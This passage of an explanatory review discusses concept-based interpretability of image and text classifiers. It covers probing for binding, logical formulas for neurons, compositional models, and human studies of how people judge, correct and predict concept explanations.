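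| Activations and classifier | Binding recovered, beyond features |
|---|---|
| Summary, linear | 0.8% |
| Summary, using products of pairs of numbers | 37.9% |
| Summary, deep network | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention to selected patches | 94.1% |

A linear classifier found almost no binding information in the summary, while one that could multiply did nearly as well as a deep network. Huang and colleagues then restricted the multiplying classifier so that all red objects shared one set of weights for colour, all cubes shared one for shape, and so on. The restriction lost only 2.4 bits. Much of the binding information therefore seems to consist of products of colour and shape, as in the table of cells.

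This result looks very different from the success of linear classifiers on CLIP, but the scenes in that work mostly had two objects. When Koishigarina and colleagues added more objects, accuracy on images fell to about 60 per cent. The networks also differ, though not by much on Huang's measure. For coloured shapes, the figure was 42 per cent for DINOv2, 48 per cent for CLIP and 56 per cent for a version of CLIP that takes larger images. For photographs, all three were between 40 and 47 per cent.

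A concept vector is also a linear tool. In a crowded scene, a summary activation can score high on the vectors for both "red" and "cube" even when none of the cubes is red. The patch activations contain nearly all the information that the summary lacks, so the choice of activation matters at least as much as the choice of method. However, Huang and colleagues point out that the network may not use the information these classifiers extract.

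### Logical formulas for single units

Another approach describes what a single unit responds to by combining people's labels with AND, OR and NOT. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) do this as follows:

1. Run the network on images in which people have labelled every region, and mark the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent.
2. For each label, divide the area that both the label and the unit cover by the area that at least one of them covers.
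3. Keep the ten labels with the highest overlap.
4. Extend each of them with another label, keep the ten best formulas, and repeat.

The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" described one unit in a network that recognises scenes. A longer formula showed that another unit, which had seemed to detect bullrings, responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Across the layer's 512 units, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Some increase was almost inevitable, because a formula of up to ten labels can still be a single label. The fit remained poor. If a unit and its formula each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.099 means they share about 180.

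Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, only ten narrowed a concept by excluding part of it, like the unit for water that isn't blue. Other formulas were lists joined by OR, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas think the unit with this formula detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Bruner's students found "or" rules hard to discover, but here the "or" may come from the available labels rather than from the unit.

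An explanation that closely fits a unit's behavior can also reveal a flaw in the network. The same paper examined a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The better a unit's explanation fit, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). Many of the best-explained units followed crude rules, such as responding when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second.

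The search can miss the best formula. Suppose a unit responds only to red cars, and "red" and "car" each cover 1,000 pixels, 100 of them shared, so each label alone has an overlap of 0.1 with the unit. If ten other labels score slightly higher, the search drops both and never tries "red AND car", which fits perfectly.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of the permitted form, in about the same time as the earlier method. When the labels overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier method's formulas were not the best available. Even the best formula can use only the labels in the dataset. According to *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such explanations, the method also needs images with labelled regions and mainly suits units in convolutional networks, an older type of image network.

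These formulas combine concepts by strict logic, so they cannot reproduce overextension. The cut-off in step 1 also removes any differences in typicality. The formulas also do not show that the network combined anything. The formula about water describes where one unit responds, but the network may have no separate concepts of water and blue.

### Models built from meaningful parts

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, propose a more general way to describe how a model's parts combine. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they fit together. They draw a model as a diagram in which boxes stand for processes and wires for the variables passed between them. The calculation the diagram represents depends only on what each box does and how the wires connect the boxes, which is the principle of compositionality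 applied to a model.

A diagram, unlike a sum, can represent "dog house" and "house dog" differently, because the two words can connect to different inputs of the same box. But a diagram alone does not make a model understandable, since we can draw any neural network this way and most of its internal boxes and wires will still mean nothing to us. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable when it has a rich structure whose parts have human meanings. Their examples include causal models and models based on conceptual spaces.

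We can draw the railway bottleneck model as two boxes. The first turns a photograph into scores for "near the track" and "walking", and the second turns those scores into a verdict. We can safely conclude some things from the diagram, such as that the "walking" score cannot affect the verdict if no path leads from one to the other. However, leakage can make a label wrong about what information its score carries.

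The proposal works best for models designed with such a structure from the start. It doesn't give a way to find meaningful parts in a network that has already learned its own structure. Tull and colleagues leave open how far a model could learn such a structure from data.

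## Whether explanations match the concepts of the people who read them

A diagram or concept vector may describe a network accurately and still mislead its reader. Only studies with people can show what readers conclude from an explanation.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or sensible, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output.

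An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose a railway classifier reports danger whenever it detects a certain hut, because almost everyone near the track in its training photographs had the hut behind them.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Can people predict the verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The person is near the track" | Yes | No | Only when the hut and the person's position point the same way |
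| "There is a hut in the background" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A full list of the classifier's weights | No | Yes | No, because nobody could do the arithmetic |

The explanation in the top row could still do well in a badly chosen test of simulatability. Suppose that in 90 of 100 test photographs, the hut and a person near the track are either both present or both absent. A reader who thinks the classifier goes by the person's position will predict those 90 verdicts correctly. Only the other ten photographs can reveal the error, so a good test needs cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions.

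*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2022) made prediction the central test of explanations. HIVE, a framework also from 2022, tests visual explanations on people too. Müller and Klausing list Colin's work among several studies in which concept-based explanations helped people detect a model's biases. Those studies typically used single features that fit in a small patch of an image, such as a watermark on a medical image. A person's distance from a track is harder to isolate because it is a relation between two things, and any picture of it also shows many other things.

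An explanation can also include more concepts than people want to see. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model for birds used 112, so a complete explanation of its output would be much longer than those participants wanted.

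### Generalising and making mistakes

Müller tested whether people appreciate it when a classifier generalises. Her 33 participants each saw 60 railway scenes with a verdict and five concept images, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The concept images matched the scene in different ways, and the table gives examples for a scene of someone walking on the tracks.

| What the five images had in common with the scene | Example | Mean rating |
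|---|---|---|
| The action and the relation to the tracks | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| The relation, with varied actions | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| The relation, with the same wrong action each time | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| The action, with varied relations | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

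Participants rated the sets with varied actions lower than the exact matches and about the same as the sets with a wrong action. Müller had expected the varied sets to score as high as the exact matches, since a classifier that groups people on tracks together, whatever they are doing, has arguably recognised what makes the scene dangerous.

People's labels for the sets suggest that they often recognised the general concept. Their labels mentioned the relation to the tracks for 94 per cent of the sets with varied actions, and an action for only 37 per cent. "Person on tracks" correctly describes what those images share. Yet the same people gave these sets lower ratings, perhaps because they compared each image with the original scene instead of looking for what the whole set had in common.

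The ratings also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the verdict. When the AI called a scene dangerous, exact matches averaged 90.8 among people who agreed and 40.7 among those who didn't. People who agreed gave even sets that shared only a surface feature an average of 44.3, slightly more than those who disagreed gave exact matches. Müller had told participants that they could decide for themselves how to weigh the verdict and the images, so the ratings are a rough guide to what people thought the classifier had represented.

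Participants may also have had a good reason to give lower ratings to sets with varied actions. Müller and Klausing later pointed out that what someone is doing near a railway can affect how dangerous the situation is, so ignoring it may be a fault.

### A background that should vary

Müller and Klausing's own experiment therefore included a clearly irrelevant feature. They took all their photographs from a railway testing site, where the backgrounds differed only in appearance. Their 59 participants, aged 19 to 61, each rated 128 combinations of a scene, a simulated verdict and five concept images.

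The researchers independently kept or varied the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person was facing, the person's action and the background. All five images matched the scene on a feature when the researchers kept it, but only two or three did when they varied it.

| Feature | Mean rating when kept | Mean rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
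| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

If a classifier ignores the background, the images that activate it in a similar way should have different backgrounds. If all five images have the same background, the classifier may fail with other backgrounds. Participants who understood this should have given higher ratings when the background varied. All participants had watched an instruction video that used dog recognition to explain that too much similarity raises doubts about robustness.

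Only five participants (8.5 per cent) rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher on average than the same background. Fourteen (23.7 per cent) preferred the same background by at least that much, and the other 40 had no preference of that size. The small average difference therefore doesn't come from two large groups with opposite preferences.

The pattern looks like a judgement of weighted similarity, as in prototype theory. Distance has the most weight, followed by direction and action, and the background has almost none. These weights are sensible for judging whether two scenes are equally dangerous. But to detect a shortcut, a reader has to give the background a negative weight, so that a match there counts against the classifier.

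Müller and Klausing similarly suggest that participants may have replaced a hard question, whether the classifier used a feature, with an easier one, whether the feature matters to danger. In another of Müller's studies, people gave a person-detection system lower ratings when it missed people in danger, although she had told them that the system could not judge danger.

The background made no difference to ratings when the images kept the right distance, but people preferred the same background when the distance varied. Müller and Klausing conclude that people are indifferent to overfitting, in which a model uses irrelevant details as well as relevant ones, and even reward shortcut learning, in which it uses irrelevant details instead of relevant ones.

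The evidence that people reward shortcuts is weaker than the evidence that they are indifferent to them. The analysis tested 31 effects, so we would expect one or two to look significant by chance, and the more complex interactions only just reached significance. The preference may also have an innocent explanation. When people explain things to one another, they may keep irrelevant details constant to make the important difference stand out. Müller and Klausing call this idea highly speculative.

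The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were not experts in railways or AI. The classifier was imaginary and the scenes were still photographs, so train drivers watching a real system might respond differently. The task was easier than real use in one respect, because every image had the same background. A real set of images might share only sunny weather or a rural setting, which people are less likely to notice.

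The experiment also measured approval rather than understanding. Someone could notice the repeated background, suspect a shortcut and still give a high rating because the classifier's answer was right. The researchers didn't ask participants which features the classifier had used, or what it would decide about the same person in another place. The results show that people do not penalise a repeated background, but leave open whether they could predict its effects.

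### Corrections by doctors and card players

Furby and colleagues used concept bottleneck models to test people's performance as well as their opinions. In one of two experiments, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. A model gave its answer with scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The doctors could change any score with a slider and see whether the model's answer changed.

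The doctors were right 78 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent. No doctors worked without the model, so we can't tell whether it helped them. Seven of the 12 doctors changed concept scores, 93 times in total, and were about as accurate as the other five (78.6 and 78.0 per cent).

In the other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. The model recommended moves based on pictures of the cards, and the researchers compared each player's moves with a standard strategy. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. One version of the model recommended the best move 99 per cent of the time. The other did so 81 per cent of the time, because the researchers had trained it on aces and sevens in a different style.

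| What players saw | Correct moves with the better model | Correct moves with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| The move and the concept scores | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Concept scores seem to have helped, but the p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.08. Blackjack is also an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on what a total of 16 is, whereas people don't agree in this way about danger. A blackjack player can therefore see at once whether the model has misread the cards.

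Of the 52 players who could change the scores, 23 did so, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. In both experiments, people's changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate, but they usually did not improve the model's answers and often made them worse. The exception was the worse blackjack model, which had more errors to correct.

When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections, the answers improved, but the simulation used the recorded labels, which follow the same conventions as the training data. Doctors choose which scores to change according to what they think is important, and the model may rely on other concepts. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the model's answer. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people differed widely in the concepts they identified, and models did worse with those concepts than with concepts the models had identified.

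Furby and colleagues classified about half of the doctors' changes, and two thirds of the players', as exploration rather than correction, because people moved a slider only part of the way or moved it more than once. Someone who checks what the model would predict if a lesion were scaly doesn't expect the new prediction to be right for this patient. Such exploration could improve simulatability without improving accuracy, but neither study asked people to predict the model's answers.

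Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often doctors agreed with the model. Doctors agreed with it on 82 per cent of the photographs where they left the scores unchanged, although it was right on only 70 per cent of the ten photographs. The researchers interpret this as too much trust. If the doctors were right 78 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated to the model's, we would expect agreement of about 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 61 per cent. The higher figure could mean that doctors followed the model, but some photographs may have been difficult for both. Doctors may also have left the scores unchanged because they already agreed with the model.

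Among players who changed scores, agreement with the model rose from 77 to 83 per cent after the changes. This is weak evidence of trust, because players can adjust the sliders until the model recommends the move they already wanted.

A questionnaire about the quality of the explanations was also uninformative. Players who saw the better model's concept scores gave a rating of 0.78 out of 1, and players who saw no explanation gave 0.74. People evidently can't be relied on to notice when an explanation is missing, let alone unfaithful.

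Corrections have worked better when the user is the authority on the concept. Furby and colleagues describe a system that recommends documents using concepts from a person's profile, some of which the person supplied. Editing these concepts improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20 to 47 per cent. Readers know their own interests best, whereas a doctor's idea of "scale" has to match the labels that other dermatologists gave the training images.

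### Labelling, matching and predicting from discovered concepts

When a method discovers its own concepts, researchers often test whether people can understand them. De Santis and colleagues had 72 people answer 18 questions each about concepts from several models. In some questions, participants chose the image that best represented a concept. In others, they found an intruder in a set of images or named what a set had in common. The researchers report that participants found the concepts from the team's model more intuitive than those from competing models.

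Finding an intruder shows that a set is coherent, but not that the reader has identified the concept the network uses. If five photographs show a person near the track in front of the hut and a sixth shows neither the person nor the track, people can find the intruder by noticing that either one is missing. Naming the set is more demanding, but people can still agree on a name that doesn't match the network's concept.

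De Santis and colleagues call the match between a model's concepts and human ones "alignment", and say that supervised bottleneck models always have it. The bird models are a counterexample, because the majority vote changed what the unit named "black wings" learned.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used a matching task in *ConEx*. Fifty-eight people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images best matched it, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. All five sets came from the same class of object.

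| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

MCD, another method that discovers concepts automatically, did much worse than ACE at matching, although people found at least as many of its concepts recognisable. People may recognise what a set shows and still be unable to tell it from the class's other concepts. In this study, people described different MCD concepts more similarly than they described different ACE concepts.

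ConEx had an advantage because it starts from a language model's list of visual attributes, such as "yellow beak", and looks for them in the images, while ACE starts from clusters of activations. Concepts that began as words should be easier for people to match. But a method that starts from words will miss any concept that a network uses and the language model doesn't list.

Elisha and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by revealing or hiding the regions their method marked as important and recording how the network's confidence changed. ConEx did best on these tests too, and they think this supports the view that faithful explanations are easier to understand. But one method's success on both measures doesn't show that faithfulness makes explanations easier to understand. The evidence would be stronger if people understood a faithful explanation more easily than an unfaithful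 version that looked equally sensible. The researchers were also testing their own method against its rivals, as in De Santis's study.

In Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, comprehensibility is part of the training. Their model classifies texts using 20 concepts, each of which gives more attention to some words than others. One language model summarises a concept from the texts in which it is strongest. Another then uses the summary to highlight words in new texts. Training penalises the difference:

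penalty = importance of the concept × sum of (attention − highlighting)²

Suppose a concept gives three words attention of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the language model highlights them at 1, 0 and 0. The squared differences add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. If the language model had highlighted only the last word, they would add up to 0.81 + 0.01 + 1 = 1.82. The model therefore learns concepts that a short description can capture.

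Sun and colleagues report that people also found these concepts easier to understand than those from existing methods. They tested simulatability as well, and say that explanations that highlight irrelevant text reduce people's trust.

The classifier's only input is each concept's total attention to the text, so the explanation is part of the calculation. But the model processes the whole text before it assigns attention, so the attention a word receives can depend on other words. A reader who sees only the highlighted word may not know why it counted. The penalty makes the highlighted words fit a description, but it does not necessarily make them sufficient to predict the answer.

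### Which concept has which name

In Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, interpretability has a formal definition that is close to simulatability. A model m turns an input x into an answer, a reader h does the same in human terms, and a translation τ turns the model's terms into the reader's. The model is interpretable to that reader if, for every input,

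τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

The reader should reach the same answer whether they translate the model's answer or translate its input and work out the answer themselves.

Suppose a model has two machine concepts, u₁ and u₂, and classifies a scene as dangerous whenever u₁ is present. A reader thinks a scene is dangerous whenever someone is near the track. Whether the model's rule matches the reader's depends on which machine concept we call "near the track".

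| u₁ | u₂ | Model's verdict | Reader's verdict if u₁ is "near the track" | Reader's verdict if u₂ is "near the track" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Present | Absent | Dangerous | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| Absent | Present | Not dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| Absent | Absent | Not dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

If u₁ and u₂ always appear together in the photographs, only the top and bottom rows occur, and both ways of assigning the name work equally well.

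Agreement in all four rows would still not show that the name is right. Suppose u₁ detects the hut but we call it "near the track". A reader who relies on our translation will agree with the model every time, because we tell the reader that someone is near the track whenever there is a hut. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the translation to be sound, meaning that the name must apply to the same objects as the machine concept. It is sound to translate "red" as the Latin *rubrum*, but not as *unum*, which means "one".

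Researchers use labelled examples to match machine concepts to names. In a supervised bottleneck model this happens during training, but discovered concepts have to be matched afterwards, in a separate alignment step. Ten concepts and ten names can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and some concepts may not fit any of the names. De Santis and colleagues pair each human label with the learned concept that fits it best, but even the best fit may be poor.

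The definition is also easier to check with concepts than with pixels. Even a 10 × 10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, while ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. This saving depends on the concepts containing everything in the input that affects the answer, which is not the case when there is leakage or a side channel.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that interpretability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. But their definition doesn't specify whether the reader's answer, h, is the reader's own opinion about danger or a prediction of the model's output. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on the hut can predict its outputs perfectly while disagreeing with many of them. The classifier counts as interpretable to this person only if h is the prediction. Müller's participants may have given their own opinions when she was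 interested in what the classifier had represented.

The requirement of soundness also assumes that a name applies to a definite set of objects. The paper uses the same formal concepts of objects and attributes as Poeta and colleagues, and adds a probability when it is uncertain whether an object belongs to a concept, so a patch might be red with a probability of 0.9. But a person who is quite sure of a patch's colour may still call it a poor example of red, and people asked twice whether a parachute is a vehicle may change their answer. For concepts like these, a translation could be sound for clear cases, but there may be no correct answer for the rest.

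### Concept frustration

Even when every concept is named correctly, a reader can misunderstand how the concepts are related. For example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat knows what the distances to the two poles mean, but the way they change together looks contradictory without the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call such a contradiction concept frustration.

Parisini and colleagues borrow the term "frustration" from physics. If three neighbouring magnets each tend to point the opposite way to the other two, at least one pair must end up pointing the same way. The researchers test for a missing concept by looking for the same kind of conflict among two known concepts and a third direction in the activations. They measure frustration as the product of the third direction's similarities to the two known concepts, which is 0.36 in the earlier example. For each pair of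 known concepts, they take the third direction that gives the highest value, and then average over all pairs.

The similarities give a difference between two directions more weight if it affects the model's answer. For example, the concept vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.6. If the second unit matters only a tenth as much to the answer as the first, the similarity becomes (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 0.43. Two concepts that seem opposed in the activations may therefore push the model's answer the same way, which could be why ordinary cosine similarity didn't reveal the flat-Earth problem.

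Parisini and colleagues also worked out how a missing concept limits a bottleneck model. In the simplest case, the answer depends equally on one known concept and one missing concept. Let c be their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the known concept has a variance of 1, and so does everything about the answer that it cannot reveal, the best possible accuracy is

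½ + arctan(1 + c) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. This gives 81 per cent when c is 0.5, 75 per cent when it is 0 and 65 per cent when it is −0.5. A missing concept does the most damage when it works against a known one.

In 600 simulated datasets, bottleneck models were significantly less accurate when the missing concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them. Ordinary networks showed no significant difference, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder. The conflict also distorted the relations between the known concepts and made the bottleneck models worse at predicting them, so a reader would see the right concept names with less accurate scores.

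Two tests used real data. One model detected sarcasm in news headlines from their positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the strength of the sentiment. Headlines with stronger sentiment tend to score higher on both kinds, although the two are otherwise opposed. The other model distinguished gulls from terns by their white upper parts and gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both cases, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one.

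The evidence from these tests is modest. Both results had a p-value of 0.049, from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The researchers also chose the missing concepts because they already knew these conflicted with the others, so the tests don't show that the method would find an unknown concept.

Parisini and colleagues compare the change in the model to how people's understanding changes when they discover a new explanatory factor. This fits the theory view of concepts, which holds that what people know about things includes beliefs about how they are connected. But the measure compares directions inside models, not readers' beliefs. The sentiment scores came from another network, and the study had no participants. To find out whether frustration corresponds to human confusion, researchers would need to show people the concept scores and test whether they notice the contradiction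 and whether naming the missing concept helps them predict the model's behavior.
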